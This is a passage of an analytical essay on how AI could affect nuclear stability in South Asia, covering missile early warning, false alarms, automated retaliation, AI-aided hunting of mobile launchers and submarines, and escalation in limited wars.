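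Radar cannot show what is inside a warhead. Software may identify the type of missile from its speed and path, but many Indian and Pakistani missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 46 seconds over Pakistan, according to Pakistani military figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. Pakistan did not fire back. After India struck Nur Khan air base with a BrahMos cruise missile in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the government had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear (NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025)). Better pattern recognition would have helped little with that judgement.

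### What AI could improve

False alarms are common, and AI could probably help filter them out. From 1977 to 1984, the only years for which the United States has released figures, its systems gave an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year. About 5 per cent of these, or 130 a year, needed further evaluation. Causes of false alarms have included flocks of geese and the rising moon (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2004, *When early warning is no warning*). Sunlight reflected from clouds and snow also interfered with satellite detection. These causes recur, so software has many examples to learn from.

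Assessing alarms faster would also help. In one 1980 incident, NORAD took eight minutes to establish that an alarm was false. In South Asia, a real missile would have landed by then. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, because it finds patterns faster and analyses more data than a person can. Horowitz also sees a benefit in the extra time, because people under time pressure fall back on quick, intuitive judgements, and a few more minutes may let them reason more carefully.

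Human operators also get tired and make mistakes, and new missiles will give them more to track. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* notes that Pakistan's Ababeel, which is meant to carry several warheads that separate in flight, adds to this burden. Software could follow all the warheads at once and combine radar and satellite data into one picture. The Indian company Digantara is working on space-based sensors to detect missiles while their engines are still burning. Its chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the technology, told The Week (*Seconds matter*, 2026) that better detection "makes restraint more likely".

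AI might also protect the communication links that carry warnings and orders. A government that trusts these links has less reason to let officers in the field fire nuclear weapons on their own authority. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the United States has begun to use AI in the cybersecurity of its nuclear communications, but that nuclear uses have lower priority than intelligence analysis and planning.

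Some Chinese scholars take the stabilising case further. According to Saalman, a 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear rivals distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. The argument applies well to India and Pakistan, which have often misread each other. But the Tsinghua report also warned that AI would help to find mobile launchers and so increase the pressure to strike first. In 2025 another Chinese expert cautioned that leaders may doubt an opaque system's output in an emergency, when they need it.

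### What could go wrong

There is no dataset of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train models on simulated ones, as Horowitz points out, and a model may fail when reality differs from the simulation. More real data exists for detecting missiles. Iran has fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel since 2024, so Israel has plenty of real launches to train on. But there is no similar record for the harder task of judging whether a launch is the start of a nuclear attack. Messmer adds that signals in a crisis look different from those in peacetime, and that each crisis depends on the history of the states involved.

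An enemy could also deceive the software by hacking in to alter the data it receives, or by using decoys that imitate the pattern it has learned to recognise. India and Pakistan would have little reason to fake a nuclear attack on themselves, but a third party might. Either country might also try to blind the other's warning system before a conventional raid, and the blinded side could easily mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike.

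Models often attach a confidence score to their output. The score shows how often such alarms are real only if someone has checked it against many real cases, which nobody can do for nuclear attacks. A colonel who reads "97 per cent" on a screen may still take it to mean that 97 out of 100 such alarms have been real. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI systems are known for projecting confidence when they are wrong. If the model is a neural network, the colonel may also be unable to find out in two minutes what produced the number.

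Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, makes this worse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft as threats and shot several down, although people were supervising it. Horowitz also worries that commanders who trust the software will cut the number of watch officers, leaving fewer people to notice a mistake.

But Horowitz doubts that armed forces would automate warning completely, because they want their systems to work and test them, and because political leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He also points to the opposite mistake, in which officers distrust software that is right and ignore its evidence that an alarm is false. These are good reasons to doubt that any state would fully automate nuclear warning, but they are less reassuring about a watch officer who is still formally in charge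 with only 30 seconds and one number to go on.

### How far to believe an alarm

How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded, as well as on the quality of the sensor. As a hypothetical example, suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any one occasion is 1 in 10,000.

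Out of a million occasions, 100 would be attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. The other 999,900 would produce about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would be right 99 times out of about 1,100, or 9 per cent of the time. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same million occasions would produce 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

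| Illustrative case | Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Quiet period, better sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Crisis, sensor under strain | 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |

The sensor is the same in the first two rows, but the crisis changes how much people should believe its alarm. If leaders overestimate the danger and the true chance of attack is still 1 in 10,000, they will be 91 per cent sure that an alarm is real when they should be only 9 per cent sure. A crisis may also make the sensor less accurate, as in the last row, because the sky fills with aircraft, drones and jamming.

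India and Pakistan came close to such a situation in February 2019. After a suicide bombing in Kashmir, India bombed a site in Pakistan, and Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, reportedly considered firing several missiles if Pakistan did not return him, and Pakistani officials said they would have retaliated threefold. A Pakistani officer who saw an unclear radar track that night would have had good reason to believe it showed a missile launch. But the missiles were presumably conventional, so the officer could have correctly identified a launch and still mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

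Combining sensors can help a great deal if their errors are unrelated. If two such sensors, each as good as the one in the example, both raised the alarm in the quiet period, the chance of a real attack would rise from 9 to about 99 per cent. If the same thing had triggered both false alarms, the second would add nothing. In 1968 an American B-52 bomber crashed after circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that its crew could confirm that the radar was intact if contact failed. If the bomber had hit the radar, NORAD would have lost contact with both at once and might have taken this as double confirmation of a Soviet attack. AI could create a similar dependence if one model interprets the data from every sensor.

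In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had to judge whether the alarm was real. He thought it unlikely that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust a largely untested system. He correctly reported a malfunction. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Modern software might have recognised the sunlight sooner, but Petrov's doubt about the number came from knowledge of strategy and politics, which a model trained only on sensor data would lack. In South Asia an alarm showing so few missiles would also be less reassuring, since a handful might be enough to kill a country's leaders.

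### Launch on warning and pre-delegated authority

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles after an alarm but before the enemy's missiles land. Mian and colleagues argue that leaders in South Asia would have so little time that they could only set off a response planned in advance. They could launch at once or wait for the impact, but if they waited, the warning would not have informed their decision. The physicists expect armed forces with an early-warning system to favour launching at once. In 2004 they proposed that India and Pakistan agree to do without such systems.

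The proposal leaves out some uses of a warning. A government could send its leaders to a bunker, scatter its launchers or alert missile defences. Israel uses its warnings mainly to get civilians into shelters. Even missile defences carry some risk, because the other side might mistake an interceptor for an attack. But the proposal is right that a state that could still retaliate after an attack gains little by responding to an alarm at once. India's no-first-use pledge gives it another reason to wait, since a launch on a false alarm would be a first use.

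Launching on warning also requires weapons that are ready to fire. An Indian journalist quoted by Rajaraman and colleagues reported that during the 1999 Kargil war, India kept some bombs ready for fitting at short notice and prepared at least four Prithvi missiles for a possible nuclear strike. The remaining steps still gave people time to discover a mistake, but India's newer sealed missiles and submarine patrols leave less time.

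*Pre-delegation* means giving officers authority in advance to fire nuclear weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. It appeals to a government that expects an attack on its capital or its communications. Staying in contact with mobile forces is harder, because a launcher crew that reports its position may reveal it to the enemy. Pre-delegation is dangerous because an officer whose radio has broken may think the government is dead.

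Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that AI in conventional forces may shorten the time for decisions even if it is never used in a nuclear system. If Indian drones and missiles could destroy Pakistani air bases within an hour, Pakistan's leaders might worry about losing control before they had decided anything. Pakistan has already changed its command structure to act faster since May 2025, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, although the essay argues that this leaves nuclear deterrence unchanged and may also help Pakistan de-escalate quickly. If AI made a conventional war move several times faster, three extra minutes from a warning system would make up for little of the time lost.

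### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand", to respond to a strike on its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz writes that in most accounts, the system would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order.

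Such a system is meant to deter *decapitation*, an attack that kills or cuts off a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. If retaliation will follow anyway, killing the leaders achieves much less. The system might also make leaders calmer, because they could wait out a doubtful alarm knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. But it deters only attackers who know about it and believe it would work.

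The drawback is that a mistake becomes much harder to stop. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that decapitation has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, and that automated retaliation removes this danger but brings a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of firing by mistake. The state would then have made nuclear war more likely. It would also have very little evidence for either number. A system that has not fired by mistake in 20 years may be safe, or the combination of faults that would set it off may not have occurred yet. AI could recognise more signs of an attack than older automation, but it would also lack real attacks to learn from, and nobody would be left to overrule it.

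Pakistan has some reasons to be interested in automated retaliation. Its capital is close to India, its second strike depends mostly on land-based launchers, and Lewis thinks India might try to kill Pakistan's leaders before they could order those launchers to disperse. Horowitz lists Pakistan and North Korea among the states that might be more tempted by automation because they feel vulnerable. But the Pakistani army guards its control of the weapons closely and would probably rather name human successors than trust a machine. It would also have to fear that a conventional Indian strike, or a failure of its own communications, could trigger the system.

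The case for automated retaliation looks weaker for Israel. Israel is small enough that a few nuclear weapons could kill its leaders, but it has no nuclear-armed rival in the region, and if its submarines do carry nuclear missiles, their crews could retaliate after an attack. Nuclear opacity would also stop Israel from advertising an automated response. An Iranian bomb would strengthen the case for guaranteed retaliation, although orders held by a submarine crew might provide it without automation.

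No public evidence shows that either country has built or sought such a system. Nor is it publicly known what Pakistani commanders may do if they lose contact with Islamabad, or who in Israel could order a nuclear strike if the prime minister were dead. Pakistan's assurances of central control describe how it intends to run its forces in normal conditions, which leaves open what would happen after a strike on the capital. Rules of succession, accounts of exercises in which the leadership is cut off, or details of the locks on the weapons would be better evidence, but both governments have strong reasons to keep these secret.

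## Can AI-aided surveillance find the weapons that retaliation depends on?

A government that is sure some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether a doubtful alarm is real. Pakistan gets this confidence mostly from mobile launchers, and India and Israel get part of theirs from submarines. If AI could find these weapons reliably, waiting would become dangerous because an attack could destroy them.

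### From a sighting to a strike

An attacker who wants to destroy a mobile launcher has to complete five steps before it moves away or fires:

1. **Detection.** A satellite, drone or spy notices a vehicle.
2. **Identification.** An analyst or a program decides that the vehicle is a launcher, rather than a fuel tanker or a decoy.
3. **Tracking.** Sensors follow the launcher without a break, or find it again after each gap.
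4. **Communication.** The launcher's position reaches the aircraft or missile crew that will attack it.
5. **Strike.** The weapon arrives while the launcher is still there, and it works.

A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 10 kilometres in 15 minutes. If nobody watches it during that time, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²). The area grows with the square of the delay, from 35 square kilometres after five minutes to about 5,000 after an hour. A heavy launcher needs roads or firm ground, so the search area is smaller than the circle, especially in mountains. But a conventional warhead wrecks vehicles only within tens of metres, and even a nuclear warhead of the size India probably has would wreck them in only a small part of the 15-minute circle.

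AI could help most with detection, identification and tracking. By 2018 the American company Planet had about 150 small satellites that photographed most places daily at a resolution of three to five metres per pixel. At three metres, a picture of all of Pakistan contains some 90 billion pixels, far more than analysts could search by eye every day. Software can compare each picture with the previous one and flag what has changed. But it cannot identify much at that resolution, since a 15-metre launcher is only five pixels long at three metres per pixel. The pictures may show that vehicles have left a missile garrison, but looking for them then requires a higher-resolution satellite or a drone. Horowitz thinks algorithms could eventually combine such sources fast enough to follow launchers in nearly real time.

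Mistaken identifications would cause the same trouble as false alarms in a warning system. If 100,000 lorries are on the road and a program misidentifies one in a thousand as a launcher, it will report 100 false launchers along with the real ones.

The success rates of the steps also multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the sequence succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. If AI raised the first three to 99 per cent while communication and the strike stayed at 90, the total would rise to 79 per cent. That is a large improvement, but still far short of what disarming a nuclear state would require.

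### Why 90 per cent is not enough

Suppose Pakistan had 30 launchers and India could destroy each of them with the same probability, p, whatever happened to the others. The chance that none would survive would be p³⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of the 30 survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 3 |
| 95% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 74% | 0.3 |

To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 30, India would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent against each one. Few weapons are that reliable even against a stationary target.

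Missile defence could make a first strike more tempting. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang estimate that if India destroyed 90 per cent of Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, perhaps five missiles would be left. That would normally deter any reasonable Indian leader, but one who thought interceptors could stop those five might be tempted to strike. In the example with 30 launchers, suppose each carries one missile and India's defences stop 80 per cent of the missiles that survive the strike. The chance that nothing gets through rises from 4 to 55 per cent. India's defence research agency once advertised an interception rate of 99.8 per cent, but Clary and Narang did not believe it and judged that India's defences were nowhere near able to stop five warheads.

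The p³⁰ formula assumes that each success or failure is independent, which is unlikely. If one program identifies all the launchers, a type of camouflage that hides one launcher from it will probably work everywhere. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the system works well and destroys each launcher with 99 per cent probability. In the other 20 per cent of cases, Pakistan has found a way to defeat it, and the probability for each launcher drops to 54 per cent. The average is still 90 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 30 is now 59 per cent instead of 4 per cent, and there is a 20 per cent chance that about 14 survive. Shared errors therefore make complete success more likely but the worst failure far worse, and the attacker would not know in advance which to expect.

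Decoys cause shared errors and use up the attacker's weapons. If Pakistan hid 30 launchers among 60 decoys and India could not tell them apart, 45 accurate weapons would hit only 15 launchers on average. Decoys can be cheap, because a launcher is basically a converted articulated lorry.

### The new era of counterforce

The best-known argument that nuclear weapons are getting harder to hide comes from two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a Belfer Center summary of their research, lists three ways states have protected these weapons: putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers, hiding them, and building so many that some would survive an attack.

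Concrete protects weapons less well now that missiles are more accurate. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press calculated that the chance had risen to about 90 per cent by 2017. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to cause little fallout, so an attacker could expect to kill far fewer civilians. Better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have made weapons harder to hide, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War. Lieber and Press treat AI as one of several computer technologies that add to these trends. They expect strong states to be able to keep their arsenals survivable and weaker ones to struggle.

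Lieber and Press have better evidence for silos than for mobile weapons. They mapped how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could watch, and found its launchers highly exposed. But they concede in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*. Pakistan falls between these cases in size, with more than six times North Korea's area. India, which would be searching for Pakistan's launchers, also has far fewer sensors than the United States.

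Ludvik adds a historical objection. Small arsenals have always been vulnerable, and stronger enemies have considered destroying them, but no great power able to disarm a small nuclear power has struck its arsenal during a crisis. Alliances, geography and fear of a conventional war helped prevent such strikes. This record is reassuring, but there have been few such crises, and better surveillance could weaken some of the reasons for restraint.

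### India's interest in counterforce

Clary and Narang apply the argument to India. They think Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile, and doubts about India's threat to answer its use with massive retaliation, have led some Indian officials to look for another response. A limited response would leave Pakistan able to destroy Indian cities. A strike on Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons might prevent that, and India could still call it massive retaliation.

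Their evidence includes remarks by former officials, more accurate missiles, and signs that India keeps some weapons ready to fire within minutes. It also includes a large improvement in surveillance between 2003 and 2018:

| | 2003 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest detail in India's satellite photographs | about 6 metres | 0.6 to 1 metre |
| Radar pictures, which work at night and through cloud | 8 metres at best, from a Canadian satellite | Two Indian radar satellites, with more planned |
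| Drones | Ranges of 160 to 300 kilometres | Israeli-made Herons with a range of up to 1,000 kilometres |

A photograph with six-metre resolution may show an aircraft hangar, while one with a resolution under a metre can show which aircraft are real and which are decoys. The Herons can carry a radar that picks out moving vehicles, so one might circle a suspected warhead store and follow any launcher that drove out. It would have to survive Pakistan's fighters and Chinese-made air-defence missiles. Since 2018 India has announced the 52 satellites and the combined sensor feed described earlier, which would fill gaps in this coverage.

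Clary and Narang give an Indian disarming strike at best a modest chance of working, and expect Pakistan to add weapons and change its deployments faster than India could keep up. Critics question whether India even wants the ability to carry one out. The Indian think tank ORF takes the argument seriously but calls its evidence circumstantial, since surveillance satellites, for instance, are just as useful for watching tanks. Clary and Narang themselves consider and reject two other explanations, that India's weapons scientists pursue accuracy without a strategic plan and that India is bluffing to make Pakistan waste money. Even if either were true, Pakistani planners would still face the same missiles and satellites.

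### How Pakistan can hide its launchers and aircraft

Horowitz's main reply to the pessimists is that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is very different from destroying a whole force. An attacker would have to track all the launchers across a large country at the same time, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved, while the enemy tried to hide them. So much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate. But he adds that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies improved faster than most experts expect. AI has improved very fast, though better software does not shorten a missile's flight time or extend a drone's battery life.

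Pakistan has several other ways to make the task harder, including large underground stores, some apparently big enough for dozens of launchers. Satellite images can show the digging, but not how many warheads are inside or how the tunnels run. India might have to aim a separate warhead at each entrance, and the store might turn out to be empty. AI would help little here, because it cannot recover information that the images do not contain.

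Pakistan could also scatter its nuclear-capable aircraft, which normally fly from only four airfields. At least 35 of its runways are long enough for them, and its pilots practise landing on motorways. Clary and Narang estimate that unless India knew where almost all of these planes were, it might need nearly 100 warheads to be confident of destroying the aircraft alone. That is about half India's present arsenal.

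Pakistan could also use AI to hide its launchers. A program could schedule their movements around satellite passes and vary their routes so that an enemy found no pattern. Engineers could photograph camouflaged launchers from the air and run recognition software on the pictures to see what gave them away. They could also test decoys this way, improving them until the software could not tell them from real launchers. There is no public evidence that Pakistan does any of this, but it would need much less computing power and far fewer sensors than a search of the whole country. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as systems that evolve together. An estimate of today's success rate may therefore go out of date as soon as one side changes its methods.

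Countering missile defences can give an adversary more reason to search for launchers. Pakistan tested the Ababeel, a missile that can carry several warheads, in response to Indian missile defences. If India found an Ababeel carrying four warheads, it could destroy all four with a single strike.

### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than lorries because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. Navies mostly listen for them, but the ocean bends sound, and ships, waves and animals add noise. AI may be good at picking out a submarine's faint, regular sound from this noise. The US Office of Naval Research has tried to build large sets of ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can. Navies could also place sensors in narrow waters that submarines have to cross, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

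Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This shows that submarines are not automatically safe, but Ludvik points out that secrecy leaves outsiders with no comparable evidence about modern boats. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will make the ocean transparent, because they have small batteries, they communicate poorly under water, and an enemy may detect them. A navy would need a huge number of sensors even to watch British or Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters.

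The safety of India's missile submarines depends heavily on the range of their missiles. India's first submarine-launched missile, the K-15, flies only about 750 kilometres, so a submarine would have to enter the Arabian Sea, close to Pakistan's navy, to threaten Pakistani cities. The newer K-4 has a range of 3,500 kilometres and could reach Pakistan from the Bay of Bengal, on the far side of India. Pakistan's submarines would have to sail around the Indian peninsula to search there. Once it is widely deployed, the K-4 will probably protect India's submarines more than AI endangers them. China is a more serious threat to them than Pakistan because it has a bigger navy and more sensors.

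India's weaker point is the small number of submarines it keeps at sea. If only one is on patrol, an enemy needs to find only that one, and satellite images can show which of the others are in port.

Pakistan is in a worse position at sea. Its Babur-3 submarine-launched cruise missile has a range of about 450 kilometres, too short to reach any major Indian city from Pakistani waters. A submarine would have to move closer to India's coast, where the Indian navy is strongest. Pakistan is also acquiring eight Chinese-designed Hangor-class submarines, which Fornasiero (2026), in *India-Pakistan Deterrence Is Not About Counting Submarines*, expects to complicate India's naval planning. But Pakistan's submarines also have conventional missions, so India would have a conventional military reason to sink them in harbour early in a war. Doing so could destroy part of Pakistan's second-strike force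 without any AI-aided search of the sea.

Israel's German-built diesel-electric submarines face much less danger, because Iran has neither the aircraft nor the sensor network to hunt for them in the Mediterranean. They must come near the surface from time to time to run their engines, which gives a capable navy a chance to detect them. They would also be easy to see if they used the Suez Canal to get closer to Iran. For now they are probably most exposed in their home port of Haifa, a city that Iranian missiles have reached. As long as some are at sea, AI-aided surveillance by Israel's present enemies is unlikely to threaten its ability to retaliate.

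### The hunts for Iraqi and Iranian launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. To destroy the launchers, the American-led coalition flew about 2,400 sorties over suspected launch areas in western Iraq. According to figures from a RAND study that the Atlantic Council cites, crews saw 42 of 88 launches, reached the launcher in time to release weapons in only eight cases, and had no confirmed kills. Even when crews saw a launch, the missile had already left.

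Clary and Narang report that the crews believed they had destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, when they had probably hit decoys and other vehicles such as fuel tankers. The coalition had also failed to identify Iraq's hiding places and surveyed launch sites before the war, whereas India has presumably spent decades looking for Pakistan's.

More recent evidence comes from Iran, where the attackers had much better sensors and AI systems that help choose targets. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers, and Israeli military officials put the figure at about two-thirds. No independent count is public. Atashjameh (2025) argues in *Ballistic Missile Launchers* that Iran can replace such losses quickly because it builds many of its launchers on ordinary commercial lorries and trailers.

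After five weeks of bombing in the larger war of 2026, American intelligence thought that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact, while Israeli officials said that only 20 to 25 per cent were operational. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, explain that Israel left out launchers that were buried or shut inside tunnels, while the American figure may have included them. If both counts were right, roughly a quarter of Iran's launchers were trapped underground and undamaged. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "completely wrong". American officials emphasised that Iran was firing 90 per cent fewer missiles than at the start of the war.

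A fall in launches does not show how many launchers are left, because crews may be hiding, saving missiles or digging out a blocked tunnel. At the end of March the missile-defence analyst Tom Karako, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called destroying Iran's remaining missiles and launchers "maddeningly difficult". Iran was also using decoys and quickly repairing damaged launchers, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*.

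By May, American intelligence estimated that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers, according to Israel National News. The increase since April may reflect repairs and reopened tunnels, or a different way of counting. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, including 30 of 33 along the Strait of Hormuz. Even in November, US officials had difficulty estimating how many missiles Iran had, and put the number at up to 2,500 (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*).

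| Hunt | What the attackers claimed | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 80 launchers destroyed | No confirmed kills |
| Iran, June 2025 | More than half, or two-thirds, destroyed | No public count |
| Iran, April 2026 | 75 to 80 per cent out of action (Israel) | About half intact (US intelligence) |
| Iran, May 2026 | Iran's military shattered (Trump administration) | About 75 per cent of mobile launchers left (US intelligence) |

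The American estimates are independent of the government's public claims, but they come from anonymous officials in one of the countries that did the bombing. Even the lower Israeli figure of 20 per cent would leave a nuclear state with plenty of launchers for retaliation, six of the 30 in the example above.

Conventional launchers are an imperfect test of how well nuclear ones would survive. In some ways they are easier to find. Iraq and Iran fired theirs repeatedly and revealed a position with each launch, whereas a nuclear launcher can stay hidden until it fires its only shot. American and Israeli aircraft also flew over Iran with little opposition, which Indian aircraft could not expect over Pakistan. A disarming strike would also have to destroy almost the whole nuclear arsenal before the enemy could launch, while a conventional campaign can go on for weeks and succeed by reducing the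 enemy's fire.

Other differences favour the attacker. A state usually has fewer nuclear launchers than conventional ones, and its enemy may have watched them for years. Guards and radio links to the leadership can make a nuclear convoy stand out. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could destroy a larger area around each suspected position. The hunts in Iraq and Iran make a perfect disarming strike look very unlikely, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating India's success rate against Pakistan.

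### Fear of being found

Pakistan has to act without knowing how good India's surveillance is. India will not reveal which launchers it has lost track of, and some Indians exaggerate what surveillance can do. In 2017, for example, a former Indian military image analyst wrote that nothing could be hidden from satellites. A Pakistani general who doubts this could still worry, because even a small chance of losing the whole arsenal is serious.

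If that worry led Pakistan to scatter its launchers early in a crisis, India would see some of them leave but could not tell whether Pakistan was protecting them or preparing to fire. Clary and Narang warn that each side could then come to believe it had to strike first.

The odds that deter an Indian leader in normal times might not deter one at that moment. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 survives, and so a real risk of losing a city. Hardly any leader would accept that risk to solve a long-standing problem. But a leader convinced that Pakistan will fire all 30 within the hour may see a strike as a way to save most of India's cities. Pakistan's generals can follow the same reasoning, and might want to use their weapons before India strikes.

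Even if AI surveillance cannot find the launchers, a mistaken belief that it can could mislead India into attacking or Pakistan into firing early. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology in its early years. Pakistan could avoid a rush to disperse its launchers by keeping them scattered and moving in peacetime. But their warheads would then be travelling by road in a country where militants have attacked military bases, and they would be further from the officers who are supposed to control them.

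## Does AI-assisted targeting keep wars between nuclear rivals limited?

Indian and Pakistani leaders are more likely to face a decision about nuclear weapons during a small conventional war than in peacetime. Armies already use AI to choose targets in such wars, so it matters whether AI makes these wars more or less likely to escalate. Long before AI, strategists disagreed about how small wars escalate, largely because they disagree about why nuclear rivals fight them.

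### Two explanations of the stability–instability paradox

Snyder's paradox is that when both sides have a secure second strike, smaller wars become more likely. Johnson describes two explanations. In the *red-line model*, each government is so sure the other wants to avoid nuclear war that it expects the nuclear stalemate to limit the fighting. It can seize a hill and fear only a conventional response. In the *brinkmanship model*, small wars are useful because nothing reliably limits them. A government fights one to frighten its rival with the risk of escalation, hoping the rival will make concessions first.

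The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the brinkmanship model to explain how a state could gain from a threat it would be mad to carry out. Nobody would believe an Indian prime minister's threat to destroy Karachi over a Himalayan ridge if Pakistan would destroy Mumbai in return. But a prime minister could believably risk nuclear war by sending troops into a fight that might escalate because someone misreads a radar or an officer panics. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to rocking a boat, where both passengers may get soaked and the one who minds more will probably give way.

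The red-line model predicts a negligible risk that a small war will end in a nuclear one, while the brinkmanship model predicts that every small war carries some risk that nobody can remove. The historical record cannot easily show which model is right, because both predict many small wars and few or no nuclear ones. If each crisis between India and Pakistan had a 2 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still be an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten crises in a row without a nuclear war.

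Jervis's warning against relying on the stalemate fits the brinkmanship model better. In his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that a limited use of force could lead to all-out war even if neither side wanted it, and he called the chance of this significant but "impossible to quantify". Governments in a long conventional war can open talks once the war becomes intolerable, but they cannot count on having time to do so in a war that might turn nuclear.

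Critics complain that the brinkmanship model is vague about how leaders lose control. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* notes that some formal models of crises leave the final step to "Nature", meaning chance. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, as summarised in a roundtable by the international security forum RJISSF, warned that talk of "great impersonal forces" helps politicians escape blame for their decisions. The complaint is fair, because leaders do not always lose control. During the Kargil war, Indian pilots obeyed the order to stay on their side of the Line of Control. Arguments that AI makes small wars harder to control should therefore explain how it would do so.

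### Kapur's argument about South Asia

Kapur (2005) argues in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that the red-line model does not fit South Asia. During the Cold War, Western governments thought the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional army and might want to seize territory in Europe. If nuclear escalation was very unlikely, the Soviet army could attack West Germany and expect to win.

In South Asia, Pakistan wants to change the border, but it is the weaker side. When Kapur wrote, India had about twice as many combat aircraft and 1.7 times as many tanks. Pakistan could match India for the first few weeks of a war, because India based much of its army far from the border, but after about six weeks India would have about 28 divisions to Pakistan's 21. If both governments were sure a war would stay conventional, Pakistan would have good reason not to start one.

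Kapur concludes that Pakistan takes risks because a full-scale war might turn nuclear. That danger discourages India from using its full strength and brings in foreign mediators, who may get Pakistan a better settlement over Kashmir than it could get alone. Johnson lists a later book by Kapur among the red-line accounts. Kapur defines the paradox as those accounts do, but he does so to argue that something else explains the violence in South Asia.

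If Kapur is right, making nuclear escalation less likely would discourage Pakistani incursions, which is almost the reverse of what Snyder's argument implies. But Pakistan would also hold back if even a small raid were likely to bring immediate nuclear war. In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Kurita agrees that the weaker side can now exploit the situation, but attributes this to the nuclear stalemate itself. Kurita also expects a cycle in which each rival develops more ways to use limited force, raising the risk of nuclear use.

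India's behaviour since 2005 fits that expectation. Kapur described India that year as refusing to strike back across the border, but India bombed Pakistan in 2019 and again in May 2025. Accurate missiles and drones probably made the decisions to bomb easier.

| Account | Why nuclear rivals fight small wars | What cheaper, more precise strikes would do |
|---|---|---|
| Red-line model | The nuclear stalemate caps the fighting | Cause more small wars, with little extra nuclear danger |
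| Brinkmanship model | The danger of escalation puts pressure on the rival | Change both the number of wars and the danger in each |
| Kapur on South Asia | Nuclear danger protects Pakistan from a full-scale Indian reply | Let India punish Pakistan without a full-scale war, unless Pakistan responds by making nuclear use more likely |

### Smaller strikes, and more of them

The best argument for AI-assisted targeting is that it could allow smaller strikes. A missile that destroys one building and kills few people puts less pressure on the other side's leaders to retaliate. A small strike can also make the attacker's intentions clearer. If India hits a militant camp and leaves the army barracks next door standing, Pakistan can see roughly how far India intends to go.

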